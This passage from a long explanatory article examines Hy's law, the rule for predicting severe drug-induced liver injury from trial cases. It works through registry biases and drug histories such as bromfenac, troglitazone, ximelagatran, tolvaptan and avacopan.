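Registries depend on doctors noticing an injury, suspecting a drug and filling in a form, and all three are more likely when the patient is very ill. Ortega-Alonso and colleagues cite a survey of 80,000 people in northern France that found DILI at 16 times the rate reported to the national agency. They also note that such surveys find a larger proportion of patients without symptoms than registries do.

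Selective reporting can double the ratio. Suppose 1,000 people develop Hy's law injury and 50 of them die, a true ratio of 5%. If doctors report 80% of the deaths but only 35% of the recoveries, the registry will receive 40 fatal cases and about 330 others, giving a ratio of about 11%.

Data from hospitals that treat the sickest patients have a similar bias. In Munich, 15% of all patients with DILI developed acute liver failure, as did 14% in one Indian hospital, compared with 4% in the Spanish registry and 2% in Swedish reports from 1966 to 2002. More than half of the Munich patients with acute liver failure already had it when doctors recognised the injury. Meeting Hy's law gave little early warning in these cases, and including them helps to explain why Munich has the highest ratio of the six groups.

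Trials find milder injuries than registries or hospitals do, because investigators test everyone's blood on a schedule. In Sweden, the median bilirubin was 18.7×ULN in patients who died or received a transplant and 5.5×ULN in those who survived. No one with a level below 4.5×ULN died or needed a transplant. A trial patient whose bilirubin peaks at 2.5×ULN counts as a Hy's law case but is probably in less danger than the typical Swedish patient was.

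This doesn't necessarily make the registry ratio wrong for predicting what will happen after approval. Some mild cases in trials stay mild because the doctor stopped the drug, while an ordinary user whose blood nobody tests might keep taking it until the jaundice is obvious. The registry patients are a reasonable guide to these injuries, but a ratio of 10% is too high for mild injuries that would have resolved unnoticed. When a patient stopped the drug and recovered, reviewers can't tell which kind of injury it was.

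### Better care and earlier stopping

Other changes since Zimmerman's time should have lowered the ratio. Devarbhavi and Andrade report that drug-induced liver failure has become less common over the past one or two decades and that its outcomes have improved, which other researchers attribute to better intensive care. The 2026 review *The contemporary epidemiology, causes, and management of drug-induced liver injury* adds that drug-induced liver failure accounts for a declining proportion of liver transplants, and lists greater awareness, better intensive care and wider use of the drug N-acetylcysteine as possible reasons. Doctors who are more aware of DILI may also stop the responsible drug before the injury becomes severe.

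Transplantation saves lives, but it does not lower the progression ratio, because FDA counts a transplant as equivalent to a death. It may raise the ratio slightly, since surgeons cannot wait to see who will recover and must sometimes operate on patients who would have survived without a new liver. In the Munich study, 18 of the 28 patients counted as having a fatal outcome had received a transplant. Zimmerman's range counted only deaths, so it is not strictly comparable with the modern figures.

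### Risk within the group of Hy's law cases

The 10% figure is an average, and the risk differs from one Hy's law case to another. The MELD score, developed for patients with advanced liver disease, combines bilirubin, clotting time and creatinine, a measure of kidney function. In Munich, about 36% of patients with a score of 20 or more died or received a transplant, compared with fewer than 2% of those with a lower score. These figures include patients who did not meet Hy's law, but they suggest that a jaundiced patient whose blood still clots normally is in much less danger than one whose clotting is failing.

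Normal clotting in both of a trial's two Hy's law cases may not justify a lower ratio, because here too the doctors stopped the drug, and normal clotting may show only that they acted in time. The most accurate predictor in the Munich study was the King's College criteria, which doctors use to select patients for an urgent transplant. Of the 25 patients who met the criteria, 88% died or received a transplant, but only 3 met them at the start, so the criteria are of little use as a precursor.

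The registries support a ratio of roughly 8 to 17% for patients whose injuries are serious enough to come to a doctor's attention. The true ratio for confirmed cases in a trial could well be lower, and for a particular drug it could be several times higher. A lower ratio would change the predicted number of deaths much more than the verdict on the drug. At a ratio of 2%, the two cases in the migraine trial would imply 33 deaths or transplants per million users instead of 167. Even if the true rate of Hy's law cases were also at the bottom of its interval, we would expect about four deaths or transplants among a million users, and the chance of none would be about 2%.

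## The early drugs behind the rule

The registries describe patients who already had drug-induced liver injury (DILI). To learn whether a few Hy's law cases in a trial predict deaths after approval, researchers have to follow drugs rather than patients. FDA cites five drugs in support of the rule. In this table, the predicted rate of severe DILI is one-tenth the rate of Hy's law cases.

| Drug | People who took it in trials | Hy's law cases | Predicted rate | What happened |
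|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilevalol | About 1,000 | 2 | 1 in 5,000 | FDA refused it; a study in Portugal revealed fatal liver injury |
| Tasosartan | Not stated | 1 | None | FDA asked for much larger trials, and development stopped |
| Bromfenac | 1,195 | 2 | 1 in 6,000 | Approved for short use in 1997; liver failure in about 1 in 10,000; off the market in 1998 |
| Troglitazone | 2,510 | 2 | 1 in 12,500 | Approved in 1997; 94 reported liver failures analysed; off the US market in 2000 |
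| Ximelagatran | 6,948 | At least 13 | 1 in 5,300 | FDA refused it; sold elsewhere until 2006, when a new trial found severe liver injury |

### Dilevalol and tasosartan

Dilevalol was a beta blocker for high blood pressure. FDA did not approve it, but other countries did, so patients took it despite the two cases in its trials. Chiralpedia, a chemistry website, dates the drug's launch to 1989 and its withdrawal to 1990. The Portuguese study confirms that dilevalol could kill. FDA does not give the number of deaths in Portugal or the number of people who took the drug there, so the death rate cannot be calculated from its account.

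Labetalol, an older drug, provides some further evidence because it is a mixture of four forms of one molecule in roughly equal amounts, including dilevalol. *Labetalol hepatotoxicity* (1990) describes 11 US reports of liver-cell damage in patients taking the mixture. Three patients died, and one had a recurrence after restarting the drug. These reports cannot show which form was responsible.

Tasosartan, another blood pressure drug, had a single Hy's law case. FDA asked for a much larger set of trials before approval, and the company abandoned the drug. Once development stopped, nobody could find out whether tasosartan would have killed some of its users or whether the one patient had an undetected illness.

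### Bromfenac

Bromfenac was the twentieth non-steroidal anti-inflammatory painkiller approved in the United States. Short trials of pain relief showed little sign of liver damage. In longer arthritis trials, ALT rose above 3×ULN in 2.8% of patients on bromfenac and in none on placebo, and two patients also had raised bilirubin. According to *Comments on FDA Draft Guidance for Industry*, which Barbehenn and Wolfe wrote for the consumer group Public Citizen, an FDA medical reviewer argued for a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US drug label. The FDA approved the drug in July 1997 without the warning, but only for up to ten days' use.

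Doctors prescribed bromfenac to arthritis patients for longer than the recommended ten days. Within six months, FDA had received reports of severe liver failure, including two patients who needed transplants. Every severe case involved more than ten days of treatment. FDA and the manufacturer then added a boxed warning and wrote to doctors, but the reports continued, and bromfenac left the market in June 1998. Barbehenn and Wolfe count at least four deaths and eight transplants.

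The trials had implied about one death or transplant for every 6,000 long-term users, and a later estimate put acute liver failure at around 1 in 10,000. The two figures agree well, but this is a lenient test because a prediction based on two cases has a wide interval. The invented migraine trial, which also had two cases and was almost the same size, gave an interval for severe DILI of 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 1,660. Most drugs withdrawn over liver toxicity would have fallen within that range.

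The two bromfenac figures may also describe different groups of people. If the estimate of 1 in 10,000 covers everyone who took the drug, the rate among long-term users must have been higher, because people who kept to the ten-day limit had none of the severe injuries.

### Troglitazone

Troglitazone was the first of a new class of drugs for type 2 diabetes. In the trials before approval, no patient had liver failure, but five had ALT above 30×ULN, and two of those five became jaundiced. ALT passed 3×ULN in 1.9% of patients on troglitazone and 0.3% on placebo. FDA approved the drug in January 1997, when ten diabetes drugs were already available. Barbehenn and Wolfe asked why the approval was not a mistake under the criteria FDA later published.

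Reports of liver failure soon followed. Troglitazone was off the British market by the end of 1997 but stayed on sale in the United States until March 2000. By then, two similar drugs with little or no sign of liver toxicity had become available. The 94 cases of liver failure that the FDA analysed confirm that the drug was dangerous, but they came from voluntary reports, so they can't be used to calculate how often it caused liver failure.

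FDA's prediction for troglitazone, 1 in 3,000 to 10,000, is higher than the 1 in 12,500 implied by the trials before approval. FDA appears to have also used a later trial, in which the US National Institutes of Health tested whether troglitazone could prevent diabetes. One of the 585 people who took the drug in that trial developed liver failure and died despite a transplant. Together, the earlier trials and the prevention trial had one death among 3,095 people, or about 1 in 3,000, so the upper end of FDA's range is probably the rate already observed in these trials.

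The prevention trial also raises a problem for the first component of Hy's law, an excess of mild enzyme rises. ALT reached 3×ULN in 4.3% of people on troglitazone and 3.6% of those on placebo. Assuming the groups were the same size, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large more than half the time. A reviewer who had only this trial and required a clear excess could have dismissed the drug's risk, even though it had just killed someone.

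The placebo group had twelve times as many of these rises as the placebo patients in the earlier trials. Fatty liver may partly explain this, since it is common in people prone to diabetes and makes aminotransferases fluctuate. The danger was clearer in the extreme readings. Two people on troglitazone had ALT above 30×ULN, and one of them was the patient who died.

### Monthly blood tests in practice

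If blood tests can detect liver injury before the liver fails, regular testing might make a dangerous drug safe enough to sell. Regulators and the manufacturer relied on this approach with troglitazone. US doctors received four letters between 1997 and 1999 urging careful use and monthly tests, but they made little difference. Public Citizen's *Testimony on Ximelagatran (Exanta)* reports that fewer than 5% of patients had received the recommended tests by the third month of treatment.

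Monthly testing would not have protected everyone even with perfect compliance, because in 19 of the 94 liver failures the patient went from normal test results to irreversible injury in less than a month. The true share may be larger than a fifth, since so few patients had regular tests that nobody can have known how fast many of the other injuries developed. Even assuming that stopping the drug always worked, monthly tests could have prevented at most about 80% of these liver failures if every patient had been tested, and about 4% if one in 20 had been. The injuries began anywhere from three days to more than two years after the first dose, so doctors could not have limited the tests to a short period of high risk.

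Stopping the drug does not always prevent liver failure. In *Discussion IB*, the transcript of a 2008 FDA workshop, the liver specialist Neil Kaplowitz warned about a patient whose bilirubin was still normal when doctors stopped the drug, but whose liver later failed. He said that troglitazone, ximelagatran and tuberculosis drugs had also caused injuries that could not be halted.

Bromfenac's ten-day limit had failed because doctors did not follow it. After both experiences, FDA had good reason to doubt that label instructions would keep deaths below the number a trial predicted.

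### Ximelagatran

AstraZeneca developed ximelagatran as an alternative to warfarin, which requires regular blood tests and dose adjustments. Of the five drugs, it had by far the largest trials. In the long-term studies, 6,948 patients were in the ximelagatran groups and 6,230 were in comparison groups, most of which received warfarin or a placebo. ALT passed 3×ULN in nearly 8% of the ximelagatran patients and about 1% of the others.

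FDA counted 37 patients on ximelagatran whose ALT and bilirubin both passed the Hy's law thresholds, compared with 5 in the comparison groups. At least 13 of the 37 had no other explanation. Those 13 give a rate of about 1 in 530 for Hy's law cases and 1 in 5,300 for severe DILI. (FDA rounds this to 1 in 5,000.)

A reviewer could instead ignore the doctors' explanations and subtract the comparison rate from the rate on ximelagatran. That leaves about 31 excess cases and a predicted rate of 1 in 2,200, more than twice the estimate from the unexplained cases.

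The estimates differ because doctors attributed most of the ximelagatran cases to other causes. AstraZeneca's *EXANTA (ximelagatran) Tablets NDA 21-686 FDA Advisory Committee Briefing Document* (2004), which lists 36 cases instead of 37, gives another diagnosis for 25 of them, such as gallstones, heart failure or cancer. It does the same for 3 of the 5 comparison cases. But the trials assigned patients to treatment at random, so gallstones and cancer should have been about equally common in both groups. If none of these 28 cases were related to the treatment, the probability of 25 or more falling in the ximelagatran group would be only about 1 in 20,000.

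Ximelagatran must therefore have contributed to many of the cases that doctors explained in other ways, but it did not necessarily cause the jaundice. The drug often raised ALT by itself, so a patient with a gallstone and raised bilirubin was more likely to pass the ALT threshold too. In the comparison group, such a patient might have had raised bilirubin alone.

The bilirubin results fit this account. Regardless of ALT, bilirubin passed 2×ULN in 86 patients on ximelagatran and 66 in the comparison groups. After adjustment for group size, the excess is only about 12 patients, close to FDA's 13 unexplained cases. This support is weak because the margin of error around 12 includes both zero and 31, but it suggests that comparing the two groups can exaggerate the danger when a drug causes many harmless ALT rises.

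| Cases counted on ximelagatran | Number | Predicted rate of severe DILI |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained cases, by FDA's count | 13 | 1 in 5,300 |
| Unexplained cases, by AstraZeneca's count, minus the comparison rate | About 9 | 1 in 7,900 |
| All patients above both thresholds, minus the comparison rate | About 31 | 1 in 2,200 |
| All patients with raised bilirubin, minus the comparison rate | About 12 | 1 in 5,600 |

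The deaths in the trials do not show which estimate was best, because experts disagreed about how many the drug had caused. Nine of the 37 patients died. Public Citizen reports that FDA's medical reviewer linked three of the deaths to ximelagatran, a rate of 1 in 2,316. FDA's later guidance mentions at least one death. Lee, Larrey and colleagues (2005), in *Hepatic findings in long-term clinical trials of ximelagatran*, concluded that no patient had died directly of liver failure caused by the drug. At a progression ratio of one in ten, 13 cases would lead to about one death and 31 to about three.

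Much of the disagreement concerned an 80-year-old man. His ALT was normal after one month on ximelagatran, 2×ULN after two and 20×ULN after three. He stopped taking the drug three days later, but his ALT went on rising to at least 30×ULN, his bilirubin reached 8×ULN and his blood began to clot too slowly. He died of a bleeding ulcer about eight weeks after stopping the drug. The autopsy found extensive death of liver tissue, and his poor clotting had contributed to the bleeding. The investigator blamed the drug for the liver injury but not for the ulcer, so whether this counts as a death from DILI depends on how strictly a reviewer applies the definition.

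AstraZeneca had already tightened its testing rules before he died, and it reported no similar case afterwards. It proposed selling ximelagatran with regular ALT tests, and Lee and colleagues agreed that testing would keep the risk low. FDA's Office of Drug Safety called the plan inadequate because it could not protect a patient whose injury developed quickly. Even in the trials, compliance with the testing schedule had been only 63%.

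In September 2004, FDA's outside advisers voted 11–1 and 10–1 that the company had not shown that the drug's benefits outweighed its risks for its two long-term uses (BioCentury, *Exanta strikes out*, 2004). FDA refused approval the next month (Pink Sheet, *Exanta NDA dropped due to liver injury*).

Ximelagatran went on sale in other countries, but in February 2006 AstraZeneca withdrew it from all 22 that had approved it, after severe liver injury in the EXTEND trial. The trial gave the drug for up to 35 days after orthopaedic surgery. The first signs of injury appeared in the weeks after treatment ended, according to Pharmacy Times' *Development of Exanta Is Stopped Amid Safety Concerns* (2006), so tests during treatment could have missed it.

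In its testimony on ximelagatran, Public Citizen had pointed out a possible delayed effect. In trials of knee surgery patients, who were treated for only 7 to 12 days, 0.27% of those on ximelagatran and 0.04% of those on warfarin had ALT above 3×ULN four to six weeks after the operation. The difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.09).

The same testimony cited a prediction, based on all 37 potential cases, of one severe injury per 2,000 patients taking ximelagatran. Critics had put this prediction on record before the drug was withdrawn. EXTEND supported the warning but could not be used to check the rate, because it tested a much shorter treatment than the trials that had produced the 37 cases.

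### Whether anyone would notice a false positive

A false positive would be a drug that causes Hy's law cases in its trials but no severe DILI in wider use. FDA's 2009 statement that it knew of none is weaker evidence than it seems, because a regulator can discover a false positive only if many people take a drug despite its cases, and the rule is meant to prevent that. If tasosartan was safe, nobody will ever identify it as a false positive. Senior's observation that FDA has not had to withdraw a newer drug over liver toxicity since 1997 has the same limitation. Senior may be right that the agency now misses few dangerous drugs, but the withdrawal record cannot show how many safe ones companies have abandoned.

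Refuting a prediction also takes much more evidence than confirming one. A few well-documented deaths are enough to show that a drug can kill. To reject a predicted rate of 1 in 5,000 with 95% confidence, researchers would need about 15,000 people who took the drug for long enough, with reliable follow-up and no deaths or transplants. Rejecting a rate of 1 in 50,000, roughly the low end of the interval for bromfenac, would take 150,000 people.

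The definition of a Hy's law case can also hide false positives. If a drug later seems safe, reviewers can decide that an undetected illness explained the cases in its trials and stop counting them. The anticoagulant dabigatran, approved in 2010, may be a false positive of this kind. Two of 5,270 surgical patients had unexplained jaundice with raised enzymes, but LiverTox, a US government reference on drug injuries, describes the liver injury seen since as rare and typically mild, with some reports of fatal cases whose cause is uncertain.

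Another weakness is that the rule came partly from the drugs that FDA cites as confirming it. Temple presented the name at a 1999 course, ten months after bromfenac left the market and more than a year after troglitazone left the British market. Participants at the 2008 workshop discussed a "Rezulin rule", which treats ALT rises in 2% of a drug's patients as a warning. Rezulin was troglitazone's brand name, and the drug's own figure had been 1.9%, so troglitazone cannot independently test that threshold. In *Discussion IB*, Temple also cites troglitazone and bromfenac as evidence that dangerous drugs cause an excess of mild enzyme rises. FDA training slides by Avigan still used dilevalol and troglitazone as examples in 2018.

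FDA's examples also came to its attention because they were dangerous or suspected to be. *Safety data and withdrawal of hepatotoxic drugs* similarly covers eight drugs that left the European or US market over liver toxicity between 1997 and 2016, including bromfenac, troglitazone and ximelagatran. It finds that trials had detected abnormal liver tests. Studying dangerous drugs can show how often there was a warning in their trials, but not how often such a warning is false. To measure that, researchers would have to start with every drug that had Hy's law cases in its trials and count how many proved safe. Barbehenn and Wolfe urged FDA to re-examine old trials, but only those of drugs that had later injured patients' livers.

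The record still has some value despite these objections. Zimmerman's 1968 warning came long before the trials of these drugs, so nobody fitted the central idea to their results. Four of the five drugs were also marketed in at least one country despite the cases in their trials, and all four caused severe liver injury. FDA approved bromfenac and troglitazone despite having their trial results, and later received reports of the liver failures that the rule would have predicted.

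If only half of the drugs with two or more Hy's law cases were dangerous, a random sample of four would all be dangerous one time in 16. So even if these four were a fair sample, they would not rule out a substantial share of false positives. The 95% lower limit on the share of such drugs that are dangerous is about 47%. The case against an individual drug can be stronger because it includes its own trial results, such as ximelagatran's 37 potential cases against 5.

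The record does not directly support acting on a single case. The four drugs that reached patients each had at least two cases. Tasosartan, the fifth drug, had only one, and its prediction was never tested.

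## Later drugs: predictions tested after approval, and injuries the rule missed

FDA's five examples all predate its 2009 guidance. Tolvaptan, which FDA approved for a kidney disease in 2018, comes closer to a planned test of the rule. FDA reviewers had published a predicted rate of liver failure five years earlier, and FDA required the manufacturer to track liver injuries among American patients as a condition of approval.

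### Tolvaptan and compulsory blood tests

Tolvaptan slows autosomal dominant polycystic kidney disease, an inherited illness in which cysts gradually destroy the kidneys. In its main trial, TEMPO 3:4, ALT rose above 3×ULN in 4.4% of patients on tolvaptan and 1.0% of those on placebo. Two patients in the trial and one in its extension were Hy's law cases, but none of the three died or needed a transplant.

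Reviewers at FDA (2013) divided the three cases by the roughly 860 patients who had taken tolvaptan over 14 months. A tenth of that rate is about 1 in 3,000, and the reviewers knew of only a handful of marketed drugs that caused severe liver injury that often. Each year of treatment slowed the loss of kidney function only slightly. The reviewers recommended against approval, and FDA's outside advisers also voted against it, 9–6, according to Pink Sheet's *Panel Nixes Tolvaptan On Weak Efficacy Data And Liver Risks*.

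The manufacturer, Otsuka, then ran another trial, REPRISE, with monthly liver tests. ALT rises were at least as common as before (5.6% on tolvaptan, 1.2% on placebo), but there were no Hy's law cases. About 680 people took tolvaptan, so two or three cases would be expected at the earlier rate, and the chance of seeing none was about 9%.

The FDA approved the drug in April 2018 on condition that patients join a safety programme. Doctors had to test each patient's liver before treatment, after two and four weeks, monthly until 18 months, and then every three months. Troglitazone's monthly tests had been only a recommendation, which most doctors ignored.

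*Five years of post-marketing liver safety data* (Lohrmann, Jaeger and colleagues, 2025) covers 10,879 people who started tolvaptan under this programme. The researchers, most of whom worked for Otsuka, identified 82 patients with possible severe DILI. Pharmacists, nurses and doctors had described 40 of these injuries as serious and potentially fatal, but Otsuka's safety team confirmed only four. One of the four was a Hy's law case, and all four recovered after stopping the drug. The team attributed no deaths or transplants to tolvaptan.

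The next table compares these results with what the three trial cases predicted. Only 45% of the patients had taken tolvaptan for more than a year, so the middle column shows the prediction if only those patients had been exposed for long enough. The true expectation lies between the two prediction columns.

| | Expected if all 10,879 were fully exposed | Expected if only 45% were | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
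| Hy's law cases | 38 | 17 | 1 |
| Deaths or transplants | 3.8 | 1.7 | None attributed to the drug |
| Chance of no death or transplant | 2% | 18% | |

The absence of deaths does not refute the prediction, because there was up to an 18% chance of seeing none even if monitoring had no benefit. The prediction is also imprecise because it is based on three cases, with a 95% interval for severe DILI of about 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 980. At the lower rate, fewer than one death or transplant would be expected among all 10,879 patients.

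The shortage of Hy's law cases is more informative. Almost no patients taking tolvaptan became jaundiced. If the drug's progression ratio were simply lower than one in ten, many patients would still have become jaundiced and then recovered. Monthly testing would explain the shortage, because doctors can stop the drug while bilirubin is still normal, and the REPRISE results fit this explanation.

Missing data could also explain part of the shortage. Otsuka had no enzyme results for 31 of the 82 patients and no outcome for 33. Three of the 82 received liver transplants, which the company judged unrelated to tolvaptan, though it didn't know the reason for one of the transplants. Two others died, one of septic shock and one of bleeding after a procedure.

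Lohrmann and colleagues also compared the programme with the earlier trials and found 0.52 cases of possible severe DILI per 100 patient-years in the programme and 1.57 in the trials. Most of the difference came from injuries that the researchers identified from laboratory results, which doctors in ordinary practice often did not send. For diagnoses such as liver failure, the programme's rate was about half the trials' rate, but the 95% interval for that ratio (0.21 to 1.22) includes 1, so the two rates may not differ.

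Monitoring is probably the main reason for the low count, so the programme cannot show how many people tolvaptan would kill without it. The drug's US label warns that acute liver failure requiring a transplant has been reported. If tolvaptan caused that failure, the rule correctly predicted that the drug could cause severe liver injury. The predicted rate of 1 in 3,000 remains untested.

### Avacopan

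Avacopan, sold as Tavneos, treats a group of rare diseases in which the immune system inflames small blood vessels. According to FDA's 2021 briefing document, 166 patients took avacopan in its main trial, a very small number for assessing liver safety. Serious liver and bile duct problems occurred in 3.6% of them, compared with 0.6% of patients on prednisone, a steroid. Seven patients on avacopan and two on prednisone stopped treatment because of liver abnormalities.

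One patient's biopsy was consistent with DILI. In another patient, liver tests worsened again after a second exposure to avacopan, which is unusually strong evidence that the drug was responsible. That patient had raised ALP, and doctors recorded impaired bile flow. The trial's clearest warning was therefore an injury that did not fit the Hy's law pattern.

The trial was also too small for a lack of Hy's law cases to be reassuring. By the rule of three, seeing no cases in 166 patients would put the upper limit on the rate at about 1 in 55 for Hy's law cases and 1 in 550 for severe DILI.

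FDA's advisers split 9–9 on whether the evidence of benefit supported approving avacopan and voted 10–8 that the safety data were sufficient, according to the news site RheumNow. FDA approved the drug in October 2021, with a label warning about liver toxicity.

On 31 March 2026, FDA (2026) alerted doctors to 76 cases of liver injury with reasonable evidence that avacopan had caused them. Eight patients had died. The injuries began after a median of 46 days. In seven patients a biopsy confirmed vanishing bile duct syndrome, in which the bile ducts are progressively destroyed, and three of the seven died.

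Sixty of the reports included enough laboratory results to classify the injury, and 38 of those injuries were cholestatic or mixed. Most of the classifiable injuries would therefore not have counted as Hy's law cases, even in a trial. Reviewers usually leave out the formula's term for severe injuries that bypass the precursor, but for avacopan that term may be large.

The eight deaths among 76 patients are weak evidence for a progression ratio of one in ten, because doctors are more likely to report fatal injuries and the 76 include patients who would not meet Hy's law. Like the reports on troglitazone, these cases can't give a rate. Such counts can also mislead about which drugs are most dangerous. In *Severe Acute Liver Injury After Hepatotoxic Medication Initiation in Real-World Data*, Torgersen, Mezochow and colleagues (2024) measured hospital admissions for severe liver injury among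 7.9 million US veterans. Of the 17 drugs with the highest rates, 11 were outside the most dangerous category in a ranking based on published case reports.

Of the 76 reports, 66 came from Japan and five from the United States. Japanese patients may be more susceptible, or Japanese doctors may have prescribed the drug more widely or reported injuries more often. In a US registry of more than 200 patients on avacopan, two had DILI, one of them severely, and there were 14 marked enzyme rises (Baranwal, 2026, *Avacopan Safety Concerns Grow Amid Liver Injury Signals, reports US registry analysis*). Both patients with DILI recovered within about two months of stopping the drug, according to RheumNow. A registry of this size could easily miss a fatal injury that affects one patient in several hundred.

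Regulators responded by watching for blocked bile flow as well as liver-cell damage. FDA's alert advises doctors to stop avacopan promptly if ALT or AST exceeds 3×ULN or ALP exceeds 2×ULN. Health Canada's *TAVNEOS (avacopan)* repeats FDA's four thresholds for stopping a drug in trials, adds raised ALP to them, and suggests more frequent tests for patients of Japanese descent.

Avacopan is now leaving several markets, mainly because regulators no longer trust the evidence that it works. FDA asked for a voluntary withdrawal in January 2026, but Amgen (2026), which had bought the drug's developer, refused. In *CDER proposes to withdraw approval of TAVNEOS*, FDA alleges that study staff manipulated the main trial's results while knowing which treatment patients had received, and cites liver injury as an additional concern. FDA (2026) published the formal notice on 30 April. In its July reply,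 Amgen (2026) called the liver risks manageable and argued that the allegations of untrue statements at least warranted a hearing.

The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted the trial's publication in June. The European Union revoked the drug's authorisation in August (Kansteiner, 2026, *Tavneos trial flagged for 'serious breaches' of protocol*). Britain's medicines regulator barred new patients from 1 September and plans to revoke its authorisation in March 2027 (MHRA, 2026). Canada is also removing the drug, with supplies for existing patients until May 2027. These decisions do not test Hy's law, because a drug with no proven benefit does not justify even a small risk to the liver.

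### Drugs that companies abandoned

Two other recent drugs never reached the market. One was TAK-994, which Takeda was developing for narcolepsy, a disorder that causes overwhelming sleepiness. In a trial whose results appeared in 2023, 3 of the 56 patients who took it met the criteria for Hy's law. The formula predicts about one death or transplant for every 190 users from this result, and even the lower end of the 95% interval is roughly 1 in 900. Takeda had already stopped the trial early and later gave up the drug. Its next narcolepsy drug, oveporexton, acts on the same receptor but showed no liver toxicity in a mid-stage trial, which suggests the problem lay in the TAK-994 molecule rather than in the receptor.

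Pfizer stopped developing danuglipron, a pill for obesity, in April 2025 on much weaker evidence. One participant without symptoms had a possible drug-induced liver injury, which resolved after treatment stopped. The drug's trials had included more than 1,400 people, and Pfizer said that enzyme rises were about as frequent overall as with approved drugs of the same type.

If that participant was a true Hy's law case and 1,400 people had taken the drug, the estimated risk of severe DILI is 1 in 14,000. The 95% interval runs from about 1 in 550,000 to 1 in 2,500, so a single case leaves the risk very uncertain. Stopping may still have been sensible, because millions of people might have taken danuglipron for years and effective obesity drugs were already available. But as with tasosartan, nobody will now learn whether the prediction was right.

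### Liver failure without an early enzyme rise

Fialuridine is the clearest example of a drug whose liver toxicity Hy's law could not have predicted in time. In 1993 researchers at the US National Institutes of Health gave it to 15 people with chronic hepatitis B. Seven developed liver failure. Five of them died, and the other two survived only after transplants.

The drug resembles a building block of DNA, and cells inserted it into the DNA of their mitochondria. Over weeks and months the mitochondria lost the ability to produce energy. Liver cells can fail in this way without bursting, so they leak relatively little ALT. FDA describes the acute liver injury as modest, and the most striking effects as severe acid build-up in the blood and failure of several organs. The patients' hepatitis also made their liver tests harder to interpret, because the virus raises enzymes too.

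The trial was large enough to reveal the severe outcome, since nearly half of its 15 patients suffered it. The mistake was assuming that a severe injury first passes through a detectable stage of liver-cell damage with jaundice, early enough for doctors to act. Stopping the drug did not save these patients, and several got worse after their last dose.

Other drugs have also caused harm without the usual enzyme warning. The epilepsy drug valproic acid can raise blood ammonia and disturb the brain without notably raising aminotransferases. Perhexiline, a heart drug sold in Europe, caused liver damage within months that looked like alcoholic cirrhosis under the microscope. If a drug is likely to harm mitochondria, investigators need tests for that mechanism, such as blood lactate, because more frequent ALT tests may not help.

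### Short antibiotic courses

Trovafloxacin, an antibiotic, went on sale in the United States in 1998. By June 1999, the FDA knew of 14 cases of acute liver failure strongly associated with the drug, among about 2.5 million patients. The agency restricted the drug to serious infections treated in hospitals or nursing homes.

Most of its trials had given little warning, because liver abnormalities were about as common as with other antibiotics. The exception was the one trial that treated patients for 28 days, in which 13 of 140 patients (9%) had aminotransferases of at least 3×ULN. FDA later found that treatment for more than two weeks substantially increased the risk of serious liver injury, though some patients were injured after only a few days.

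It was wrong to assume that trial patients take a drug for as long as later users do. The FDA acknowledges in its guidance that the usual excess of mild liver enzyme rises may not appear in trials of short treatments. It recommends testing the liver again after treatment ends, because the injury may begin later, and suggests long trials if doctors are likely to prescribe the drug for longer than the label allows.

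Even if trials last as long as ordinary treatment, short courses make injuries hard to find. Torgersen and colleagues' data show this for two drugs with similar rates of severe liver injury per year of treatment:

| Drug | People who started it | Average time followed | Severe injuries | Rate per 10,000 person-years | Rate per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moxifloxacin (antibiotic) | 376,367 | 11 days | 16 | 9.3 | 1 in 23,500 |
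| Azathioprine or mercaptopurine (immune suppressants) | 16,033 | 5 months | 7 | 7.7 | 1 in 2,300 |

A trial of 3,000 people taking moxifloxacin would have about a 12% chance of including one of these injuries, compared with about 73% for azathioprine or mercaptopurine. Yet antibiotics can injure many people because doctors prescribe them so often. Eleven of the 17 drugs with the highest rates in the study were antimicrobials. The study may have undercounted antibiotic injuries, because the researchers generally stopped following patients when treatment ended and could have missed delayed reactions. But two liver specialists who reviewed a sample of 75 admissions thought that a medicine had contributed to only 57 of them.

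### Patients the trials left out

The inference also fails if the people most at risk are missing from the trials. FDA warns that patients with liver disease may be less able to survive a liver injury, even if they are no more likely to have one. If patients with stable liver disease are likely to take the drug after approval, FDA therefore wants companies to include them in at least some late trials.

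Elevidys shows how much a change in which patients are treated can matter. It is Sarepta's gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that progressively weakens muscles and mainly affects boys. A single infusion delivers a modified virus that carries a gene into the muscles. FDA approved it in 2023 for children aged four and five who could walk. In 2024 the agency extended the approval to older patients, including those who could no longer walk, although few such patients had taken part in the trials.

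In 2025, two teenagers who could not walk died of acute liver failure after receiving Elevidys. That November, the FDA added a boxed warning and again limited the treatment to patients who can walk.

Doctors already knew from the trials that Elevidys could injure the liver, but the assumption that later patients would be similar to trial patients in susceptibility and dose proved wrong. The dose of virus increases with body weight, so a teenager receives far more than a small child. The larger dose may have contributed to the deaths, but it has not been shown to be the cause.

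Monitoring also cannot protect gene therapy patients the way it protected tolvaptan patients, because doctors cannot withdraw a gene therapy once they have given it. If blood tests show that the liver is deteriorating, doctors can still give drugs that suppress the immune system.

### Predicting the injury before trials begin

These failures are one reason to look for warnings that don't depend on patients becoming jaundiced. In 2009 FDA hoped for tests that would identify susceptible people, so that a drug could stay available to everyone else. More recently, researchers have been trying to identify dangerous compounds before many people take them.

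One approach is to grow human liver cells in a small device that imitates conditions in the organ. Emulate tested its device, the Liver-Chip, on 27 drugs whose effects in people were already known. The chip correctly identified 87% of the toxic drugs and flagged none of the harmless ones. The test included so few harmless drugs that the true false-alarm rate could still be substantial.

In 2024, FDA accepted the Liver-Chip into ISTAND (Innovative Science and Technology Approaches for New Drugs), a pilot programme for new kinds of drug development tools that do not fit its older programmes. In 2026 it also accepted a letter of intent for an AI-based tool designed to predict which compounds are likely to injure the liver, according to the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine, which cites a Reuters report of 3 June.

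FDA qualifies a tool in three steps. First, the developer submits a letter of intent describing the tool and its proposed use, and FDA accepts the letter if it considers the idea promising and practical enough to pursue. The developer must then agree a detailed testing plan with FDA, and finally submit the full evidence. Only if FDA accepts that evidence does it "qualify" the tool, which lets companies rely on it for the stated purpose without justifying it again in each application. When FDA accepted the letter for the AI tool in 2026, it agreed to evaluate the tool but did not confirm that its predictions are accurate. Companies cannot use the acceptance as a reason to skip liver tests in their trials.

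Such a tool will be hard to check for the same reason that false positives of Hy's law are hard to find. Developers need examples of both safe and dangerous drugs, but companies abandoned compounds like tasosartan and danuglipron after a single worrying case, so developers cannot confidently label them as either.

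## What a precursor must satisfy, with heart-rhythm markers as comparison

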